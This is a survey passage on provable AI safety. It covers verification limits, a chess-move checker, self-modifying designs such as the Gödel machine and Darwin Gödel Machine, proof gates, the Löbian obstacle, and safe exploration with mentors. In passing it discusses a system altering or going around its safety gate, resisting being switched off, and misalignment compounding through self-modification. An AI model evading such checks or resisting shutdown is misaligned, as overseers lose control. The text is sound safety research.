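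Alfonseca and colleagues expected the objection about restricted classes of programs and rejected it. They argue that problems such as epidemics and climate change would require a superintelligence to have a language that can express any computation, powerful sensors, and the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this puts a heavy burden on the designers. In their view, strictly speaking, safety can be shown only for systems that cannot carry out every computation, which excludes language models with external memory.

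However, a system that can run any program can still be provably safe in some respect. In Pérez-Acle's setting, a program with no instruction for opening the safe will never open it, even if it can simulate every other program internally. Provable safety depends on whether an arbitrary computation can cause the forbidden action without first passing through a part with proven behaviour.

### A chess player that nobody can analyse

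Melo and colleagues describe a design that works this way, and chess makes a convenient example. Let M be any program at all that is supposed to choose chess moves. Let J be a checker that takes a position i and a move o and outputs 1 if the move is legal and 0 if it is not. Let d(i) be the first legal move in alphabetical order. The whole system S does the following in each position that has a legal move:

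1. It runs M on the position i for at most T steps.
2. If M has returned a move o by then, it computes J(i, o).
3. If the result is 1, it plays o.
4. In every other case it plays d(i).

We claim that J(i, S(i)) = 1 for every such position i. If S plays in step 3, J has just returned 1 for the move. If S plays in step 4, the move is legal by the definition of d. S has no other way to move, so it never plays an illegal move.

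The proof doesn't depend on how M chooses its moves. M could be a strong chess engine, a neural network that learns after every game, or a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Rice's theorem still implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary M would play legally by itself. This doesn't prevent the proof about S, because every program with S's structure plays legally, so no general method is needed to decide which ones do.

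The time limit ensures that S always plays a legal move within T + c steps, where c is the time that the checker and the default move need. Without it, S would still never play an illegal move, but it might wait for M forever. The limit replaces the requirement that S eventually move, which no evidence can confirm for programs in general, with a deadline that the structure of S guarantees it will meet.

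The proof assumes that M affects the world only through the move it returns, and that M cannot alter the checker, the clock or the default. If M can rewrite those parts, the proof no longer applies to the running system. J must also be correct, but it is a short, fixed program that implements the rules of chess, and engineers can verify it by ordinary means.

The guarantee covers only what J checks, so S can play legal but terrible moves. If M never finishes in time, S plays the alphabetically first move every turn and probably loses. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing J. J can check whether a chess move is legal because chess has exact rules, but nobody knows how to write a program that correctly decides whether an arbitrary action will harm someone.

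Melo and colleagues also warn about loops. A language model that always stops after a fixed number of words can be part of an agent that calls it repeatedly and may never stop. A judge that approves each output separately also doesn't check the sequence as a whole. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of rounds, and argue that a system that always halts has decidable properties. This is correct if its inputs have a limited length, as in their example of a neural network. If inputs can be of any length, a program that receives the number n can run another program T for n steps and give a bad answer if T has stopped by then. The first program halts on every input, but whether it ever gives a bad answer depends on whether T halts.

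### Does safety require prediction?

Bieger and colleagues inferred that unpredictable systems cannot have guarantees. The thermostat is a counterexample, and the chess player is a counterexample that adapts. M can learn from every game, and its moves can surprise even its programmers, but each move is still certain to be legal.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend a more careful version of the inference. They argue that prediction is a more basic problem than giving an AI good values, because people cannot know that its values are good without knowing what it will do. Suppose a robot learns to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned a preference for red floors, in which case it might start painting the ground once somebody gives it red paint. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety does not require predicting every action. Someone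 can be confident that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will make a good move without knowing which. But they still count the claim that a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes as a prediction. Safety does require prediction in this broad sense, but a proof that a Go program will make only legal moves is then a prediction too.

They go on to argue that even this kind of prediction is impossible for a highly intelligent system:

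1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of deliberations that affect how likely it is to act unsafely.
3. So no such algorithm can exist.

The chess player is a counterexample to the second premise. Before M begins to think, it could read the two-case proof and know for certain that S will play a legal move. It would not know which move, or even whether its own choice would be legal. M may deliberate for a long time and choose an illegal move, which the checker then discards. The guarantee is about what the whole system does, so M learns nothing from it about the result of its own deliberation. The argument could still work against a proof that the agent itself will always decide to behave safely.

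Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also appeal to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have a structure similar to that system's. A controller for a very intelligent AI would then be about as complex as the AI and need checking just as much. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem is about the simplest of the optimal controllers, and that a good enough controller need not be optimal. J, for instance, contains no model of M. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their first premise rests on intuition and that their argument does not rule out probabilistic guarantees. They would accept such guarantees only with provable error margins, which they think nobody can yet provide for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

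### The wider case for impossibility

Yampolskiy reaches the strongest negative conclusion. He argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. He concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But he accepts that a problem that is unsolvable in its hardest form may still be solvable in others. He writes that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code and is safe in every sense, and he leaves the cases in between for future work.

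Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the limits of Yampolskiy's proof that AI is uncontrollable. The proof relies on paradoxes of self-reference and covers only explicit control, in which a machine takes every command literally and acts on it. They note that it would equally show that nobody can control a human being, or even themselves. They also conclude that 100% guarantees are unattainable, both because deductive systems have limits and because people do not know the axioms of the physical world. The limits of deductive systems do not support such a general conclusion. The second reason is better, because any proof about a machine rests on assumptions about the world it operates in. This is as true of the thermostat and the chess player's hardware as it is of a superintelligence. A hard guarantee remains possible, but nobody can be certain that its assumptions are true.

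Yampolskiy also argues, more practically, that conditional guarantees may not be enough. He argues that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake, and that humanity would get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem. If he is right, proving that a system has one desirable property will not justify building it. This argument is about how much safety people need, so it would hold even if partial guarantees were common.

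Großmann (2026) takes a more limited position in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He thinks that engineers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in the open-ended conditions of real use. He cites work by Agarwal and by Alfonseca and colleagues in support, and acknowledges that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. But he overstates the second result when he says it shows that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable while a system is running. The theorem concerns whether a program will ever do harm in its entire run, and checking whether the next action is on a list of forbidden ones can still be easy.

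Großmann's better arguments do not depend on undecidability. People disagree about what an AI should do, so they may not agree on what a judge should approve. Even a very low failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. Harmless outputs can also add up to a harmful result. In one of his examples, a small group of hackers would normally give up on attacking an unfamiliar software system. An AI explains the architecture, interprets logs and adapts existing code for them. Together these answers make the attack possible, but a checker that judged each one separately would approve them all because each is permissible.

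### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is decidable for them. A machine with m bits of memory, counting everything that can affect its behaviour, has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will cycle for ever. Anyone who watches it for 2ᵐ steps will therefore know whether it will ever open the safe.

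The difficulty is the length of the wait. A machine with 50 bytes (400 bits) of memory can have up to 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. That exceeds the 10¹²⁰ operations that Kornai used as an estimate of the whole universe's computing capacity. Neural networks have a similar problem with inputs. Melo and colleagues note that for a network with L-bit inputs, a verifier could try all 2ᴸ of them and pass each output to the judge, which settles the question in theory but is infeasible for anything as large as a photograph.

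Suppose that a checker must decide whether a program will open the safe within T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must spend roughly T steps on some of them. An adversary can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the limit, the program still has time to act, and the prediction is wrong. For programs with m bits of memory, the checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case, and more than about m bits of memory.

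Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One gatekeeper ran each program for the full time and was always right. The other seven used shortcuts, such as running the program for half the time or searching its text for the forbidden instruction, and at every limit each was wrong about the program written to defeat it.

These bounds apply to checkers that must correctly classify every program in advance. A sandbox that runs the program and blocks the forbidden operation if it occurs needs about T steps, and Pérez-Acle shows that no perfect advance check can be much faster in the worst case. The chess player needs a similar number of steps, because S runs M for at most T steps and then checks a single move, without exploring M's possible states.

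## Can a guarantee survive self-modification?

The chess player's guarantee depends on M being unable to change the checker. If a system can rewrite all of its own code, engineers may prove a property of the version they start and later find a different version running. For the guarantee to last, something has to ensure that each new version still has that property. One proposal is for the system to prove that a change is good before making it.

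### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that works this way. It starts with two programs. One acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its costs and rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be very little. The machine's utility u is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

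u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

When it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side takes into account every better rewrite the machine might find if it waited. If waiting were the better choice, the inequality would be false, so the machine never accepts a small improvement that prevents a larger one later. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true, because consistent axioms that misdescribe the environment can allow a proof of a false inequality. If the axioms are true, the machine has a hard guarantee about expected utility, but this guarantees safety only if the utility function ranks unsafe outcomes low enough.

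Some useful proofs are easy because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change. But most changes a programmer would want to try are not like this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI that writes code. The tool might help, or it might confuse an AI that was trained to work with a different one, and nobody knows axioms that would settle the question.

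Even when a proof exists, the machine may not find it. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. In a language with 10 instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets about 1/10³⁰ of the time, so the search could take 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Some improvements also cannot be proved, because of Gödel's theorem. A machine that finds no proof keeps its original code, so it is no worse than when it started, but it has not improved itself.

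### Trusting a successor's proofs

Another difficulty arises when a system has to judge a successor that will itself rely on proofs. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving, in some theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to replace itself with a faster agent that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything its successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent inside the world it reasons about needs a model of that world small enough to fit inside it, and the successor may be larger than the agent. So the agent would like to argue in general terms:

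1. My successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything my successor does will be safe.

The agent reasons in T, so it has to prove the second step in T. To trust all of its successor's proofs, it needs T to prove "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that whenever T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P.

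Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory proves its own consistency if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. Suppose such a theory T proves "if T proves P, then P". Adding "P is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that T does not prove P. But T fails to prove P exactly when the larger theory is consistent, so the larger theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

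If the agent trusts T completely, then T proves every statement, including "0 = 1" and "it is safe to open all the valves", so the agent's proofs are worthless. This is known as the Löbian obstacle. If the successor presents a proof that opening one valve is safe, the agent can still check it line by line and reach the same conclusion. But it can't, in general, trust proofs it has not seen.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, but after a hundred replacements the last agent has T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. An agent meant to improve itself indefinitely would become less able to trust its successors with each replacement.

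Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent tiles when it creates successors like itself, as one tile repeats across a floor. The 2013 paper showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle. In one, T includes a number k of unspecified value, and the agent trusts its successor's proofs slightly less than fully. If k is above zero and T proves a statement about k, the agent accepts the statement only for k − 1.

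This is enough for some safety properties. Suppose each agent acts only when it can prove that nothing unsafe will happen in the next k steps. Handing over to the successor takes one step, which the agent can check directly. The successor will have its own proof of k safe steps, from which the agent accepts k − 1. Together that makes

1 + (k − 1) = k

safe steps, so the agent can approve a successor that follows exactly the same rule. The argument works for any value of k, and the theory doesn't get weaker with each generation.

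Goals that an agent must eventually achieve cause a different problem, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described in 2014. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point. It may reason that it can leave the job to its successor, because the successor will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares found that simple approaches either allowed this mistake or ran into the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself.

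Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. A system that uses this method, called a logical inductor, learns to trust its future probabilities approximately. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem because the trust is never complete. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, with no useful limit on how long the inductor takes to become reliable, so it can't certify a modification planned for next week.

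Later work asks whether an agent would want to modify itself at all. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about agents that choose their whole policy in advance. If such an agent has coherent probabilities and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, it never strictly prefers modifying itself to its best other option. The article replaces this unlimited knowledge with logical induction and some further assumptions. The advantage the agent sees in modifying itself then shrinks towards zero on average over time. Because this result only covers the average, the agent may still want a bad modification on particular occasions.

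### Keeping the changes that work

Schmidhuber later helped to develop an alternative to his own proposal. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) complain that research on self-improvement usually asks whether an agent can prove that a proposed change is good, but leaves out how the agent came up with the change. They also doubt that proof makes such systems safe, because a system might optimise itself perfectly for a utility function that is wrong.

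The Future of Life Institute profile of Steunebrink's project adds that proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and that finding good candidate changes for a proof takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. It also cites the Löbian obstacle, which some of the methods above avoid for restricted goals.

Their alternative is EXPAI (experience-based AI), in which the system changes itself without first trying to prove that the change is good. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, requires each change to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system stores its knowledge in many small pieces called granules, which predict what will happen or suggest how to reach a goal. It adds new granules as it learns, relies more on those that prove useful and drops those that don't. Steunebrink calls the result a backward-looking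 "proof" of improvement. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues built such a system, AERA, and described it in a 2013 report also titled *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*.

In the slides *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink argues informally that such a system will improve. The argument assumes that the world has regularities to exploit and "is not too deceptive and adversarial". Curiosity then keeps bringing in good experience, which improves the granules. Without this assumption, an opponent could let a change succeed until the system relied on it. Rare harm is a problem even without an opponent. A change that causes harm once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without causing any. When harm occurs, the system can revert the change but may be unable to undo the damage.

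EXPAI also depends on teaching. Steunebrink wants people to impose constraints early and test whether the system understands them under pressure, until the constraints settle into stable values. This must happen before the system is powerful enough to stop anyone from switching it off. Nobody knows how to tell when a system is close to that point, and Højmark and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to infer a system's motives from its behaviour.

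### Replacing proof with benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to large language models. Their Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, a Python program that uses an existing language model to edit software. Each round works like this:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
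2. The parent studies records of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The machine tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is worse than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had improved their own tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Agents improved less when the first agent made all the changes, or when the machine kept only the latest version. The gains carried over to other models. With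 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the machine had not used during the search, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one 59.5%.

These are large improvements, and no Gödel machine has achieved anything comparable through proofs. But a benchmark score is weaker evidence than a proof, even for the claim that an agent has improved. The score rose to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but it was 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the difference is probably luck, since picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that happened to get tasks that suited them.

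A high coding score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will produce better descendants, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system therefore estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

None of these scores measures safety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could make misaligned behaviour worse with each generation. They ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits, monitored the changes and kept a complete record. They found no harmful behaviour, but the agents worked only on coding tasks.

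### Can an algorithm approve the next version?

In June 2026 the mathematician Gumbau Mezquita published *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which seems to rule out any general solution. The argument starts with systems that do not change. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly judge every program. Melo and colleagues had suggested restricting AI to finite machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an algorithm can check any one finite configuration, at least in principle, but can't settle every claim about all finite configurations at once, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Particular claims of this kind can still be easy to settle. For example, the proof about the chess player covers every possible M.

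The argument about self-modification uses a fixed rule N that turns any program x into its next version, N(x). A program x preserves its status if x and N(x) are both safe or both unsafe. Suppose that N(x) depends only on what x computes, and that N turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one but leaves a program that never produces any output unsafe. Then preserving status is a property of what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x preserves its status.

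Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell them whether its next version will be, but this doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the next version answers only when the input is 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time. The difficulty in the theorem comes from not knowing whether the present program is safe, but the conclusion is about cases where people do know.

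A different example does establish the conclusion. Let the present version print the text of some program p and stop, which is safe. Let N produce a next version that runs whatever program the present version prints and, if that program halts, then does harm. The next version is safe if and only if p never halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether the next version is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

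The theorem covers arbitrary modifications. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. The chess player is a counterexample, because M can rewrite itself after every game and never stop changing, while S always plays legal moves. Elsewhere in the paper, Gumbau Mezquita allows for such cases by noting that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes.

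The paper also argues that a second AGI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a capable enough supervisor would itself need supervising. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge unfamiliar programs without help. But checking a finished proof is much easier, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a stated rule, and a short program that never changes can verify that.

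### Modifications that carry proofs

Designers can use such a proof checker as a gate. Suppose engineers prove that the first version of a system is safe. The system may then propose any new version it likes, but the gate installs it only if it comes with a valid proof, in T, that it is safe while it runs. Safety here includes never altering or going around the gate. If T's axioms are true and the checker is correct, then every installed version is safe:

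- The first version is safe because the engineers have proved it.
- If the present version is safe, it leaves the gate alone, so the next version must have a valid proof, and it is safe too.

By induction, the guarantee holds after any number of modifications. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because no version has to prove that T is trustworthy. The engineers trust T from outside, and the gate checks each proof when it arrives. The obstacle returns if a version must prove in T that all its successors will be safe, or if it tries to replace the checker with one that uses stronger axioms. A version could still install a faster checker that provably accepts exactly the same proofs.

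Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that a change is useful, and usefulness depends on almost everything about the environment. This gate requires only a proof that the new version keeps a particular property, such as never writing to files outside its own folder. Tests can then show whether the change is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine could work this way, with a proof that each new agent keeps the property and a benchmark to compare the agents that pass.

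The gate makes the system less flexible. It rejects safe changes if nobody can find a proof, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that it also rejects safe changes whose proofs are too long for the checker. The system has to wait for each verdict, because a new version that starts work early would be acting without a guarantee. A mistake in the specification carries over to every later version, which was the 2016 objection to Gödel machines. If the system discovers that one of T's axioms about the environment is false, it can't replace the axiom on its own, and people outside the system have to step in.

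In practice, people often do the gate's job without proofs. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers at Anthropic use AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems but have to check it line by line. Yang, a researcher quoted in the report, considers verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems".

### What stays fixed

The systems in this section differ in how much of themselves they can change:

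| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | When it keeps a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software | Hardware | After a proof of higher utility |
| EXPAI | Its granules of knowledge | The controller that turns knowledge into actions | If experience supports it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's Python code | Language model, archive and selection rules | If the new agent runs and can edit code |
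| System with a proof gate | Everything outside the gate | Gate, axioms and specification | After a proof of safety |

Steunebrink describes EXPAI as self-modifying, but its controller is protected from modification, so much of what it does is closer to learning within fixed code. Training a neural network likewise changes its parameters but not the training program. The Darwin Gödel Machine does rewrite code, but not the procedure that selects and tests its agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A proof that relied on that procedure would no longer hold once they changed it.

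Fixed code is not enough by itself to make a guarantee last. A program that never changes can read another program as data and run it, so a system with fixed code may still come to behave in any way a computer can. A guarantee about such a system lasts only if its proof covers everything the system might learn, as the proof about S covers every M. The 2015 argument relies mainly on this kind of learning rather than on rewriting code. If the learning algorithm stays fixed, mathematicians can prove theorems about it that remain true however much the system learns.

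## What can be proved about an agent learning in an unknown environment?

A theorem about a learning algorithm has to specify which environments it covers, because no algorithm learns well in all of them. Suppose four lights come on or stay off, one after another, and a learner sees the first three and predicts the fourth. Each pattern of the first three lights begins two of the 16 possible sequences, one with the fourth light on and one with it off. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, every prediction rule is right half the time.

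This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible worlds, weighted equally, every learning algorithm makes the same number of errors in new situations. Learning works in practice because the real world has regularities and people design learning algorithms around them.

These theorems limit how well an agent can perform, but some safety properties don't depend on performance. The chess player with the move checker plays legal moves against any opponent, even if everything M has learned about chess is useless.

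*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to general intelligence. It defines generality relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. It also proves that the distribution matters. If an agent does better on one task than on another, a pass mark can be set between its two scores. The agent then counts as general if the distribution contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second.

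Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can destroy generality, but this overstates what the proof establishes. The proof moves probability onto a task the agent fails, and the amount moved exceeds the agent's permitted failure rate. An agent that may fail on 5% of tasks, and currently fails on none, stays within that limit after any shift of less than 5%. If it already fails on 4%, moving slightly more than 1% of the probability from tasks it can do to one it can't would exceed the limit.

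### How the prior shapes what an agent learns

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a list of hypotheses about its environment and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, and the updated values are its posterior. The prior expresses the agent's assumptions about the environment and affects what evidence the agent will ever collect.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns a probability of ½ to the second action never giving a reward, ¼ to it giving 1 from the start, and the rest to later starting times. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth.

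On a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 1, the familiar action is worth 0.5. Trying the other one once at the start is worth

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should try it. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good. If the action would have started paying at step 101, the agent never finds out. With a prior that gave more weight to late starting times, it might have kept trying after seeing exactly the same evidence.

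The designers of a self-driving car can inspect its map of the roads and correct it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects future systems to learn models of their environment more complex than any person's mental model, which would make it difficult to design safeguards into them. A guarantee would then have to come mainly from the parts designers still choose, such as the learning rule and the prior.

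### Regret when mistakes are recoverable

The usual measure of a learner's performance is its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would have in the same environment. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

One standard bound has a simple proof. Suppose a learner answers yes-or-no questions, and one of N known rules always gives the right answer. The learner goes along with the majority of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of those rules are wrong too, and it discards them. After m mistakes at most N/2ᵐ rules are left. The true rule is always among them, so

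m ≤ log₂ N.

With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, no matter how many questions it gets. In 1988 Nick Littlestone extended this kind of bound to some infinite sets of rules by replacing log₂ N with a measure of complexity now called the Littlestone dimension. If no rule is always right, typical bounds on regret grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, which is 1,000 for a million questions, ignoring constant factors.

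The proof assumes that the true rule is on the list (realizability) and that the learner finds out the right answer after each question. It also assumes that every mistake does the same small amount of harm and that the questions continue after a mistake. Ten mistakes are acceptable in a quiz, but a single mistake about whether a mushroom is edible could kill the learner.

When an agent's actions change its surroundings, researchers usually make mistakes recoverable by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that somebody regularly resets it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which makes sense only under such assumptions.

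### The two buttons

A trap is a state with a large loss from which the agent can never recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example with two actions to show that traps can make low regret impossible. Plaut and colleagues call a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and doesn't know whether it is in world A or world B. In world A, the left button gives a reward of 1 per step and the right button ends all future reward. In world B, the buttons are swapped. The agent can also wait, which is safe but gives no reward.

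Let q be the probability that the agent's first press within T steps is on the left button, and r the probability that it is on the right. Until the first press, both worlds look exactly the same to the agent, so q and r have the same values in both. This has two consequences:

- **Disaster.** The chance of disaster is at least r in world A and at least q in world B. If the agent is certain to press something, then q + r = 1, so in one of the worlds the chance of disaster is at least one half.
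- **Regret.** The best policy earns T in either world. In world A the agent earns nothing unless its first press is left, so its expected regret is at least (1 − q)T. In world B it is at least (1 − r)T. These add up to at least T, so in one of the worlds the regret is at least T/2.

An agent that tosses a fair coin once and sticks with the result has an expected regret of exactly T/2 in both worlds, so no agent can improve on this worst case. An agent that never presses anything is perfectly safe but has a regret of T in both worlds.

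Unlike the 2015 argument, this is a proof of impossibility, but it does not depend on the agent being adaptive or fallible. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would do no better, because it would have nothing to learn from before the first press. A label on the machine would help only if the agent had some reason to trust it. The result by itself also doesn't rule out safety, since waiting is safe in both worlds. But a car on a motorway may have no harmless option, because stopping to wait can be as dangerous as carrying on.

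An agent can also fall into a trap after learning a good deal about its environment if it has kept the wrong kind of information. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner that predicts only the average next state cannot, in general, avoid an irreversible outcome. For example, a robot on a narrow bridge might have one action that keeps it in the middle and another that throws it off the left or right side with equal probability. The average position is the same for both, so the planner cannot distinguish the two actions. Training a model to minimise squared prediction error pushes it towards predicting such averages.

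### Exploring until something breaks

One response to traps is to require only asymptotic optimality, which is weaker than low regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually acts as well as possible given the situation it has reached. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this requirement because its actions there make no difference.

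Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that even this weaker goal is dangerous. They assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, for any event at all, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
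2. Some other environment matches everything the agent has seen, but one more try there would bring maximal reward forever.
3. The agent must eventually act optimally in that environment too, so it can't stop after n tries. The same holds for every n, so it tries every course of action infinitely often.
4. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero.

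If ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 1 in 23,000. The agent avoids destroying itself only if the opportunity to do so disappears. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The Bayesian agent that gave up on the second action is exempt from the theorem only because it is not asymptotically optimal. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tested this, but that meant accepting that he might be missing something. To stay safe, an agent has to leave some possibilities untested, unless it can learn about them in another way.

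### Learning from a mentor

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent sometimes hand the choice to an advisor. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and that under every hypothesis the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability.

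The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and, for a while, follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, as long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The agent discards hypotheses that become very improbable, so there is a small chance that it will discard the true one.

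For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). With a horizon of a million steps, that means losing about 3% of the possible reward and delegating about 32 times, before constant factors. Those factors can be large, and in the regret bound they include N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Even with ten hypotheses, the bound is too weak to be useful for horizons shorter than several million steps, unless an unspecified constant in the theorem is small. The analysis covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

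*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with an infinite list of hypotheses about its environment. The agent selects hypotheses from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst expected reward across those hypotheses is highest. It defers to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every plan might earn nothing.

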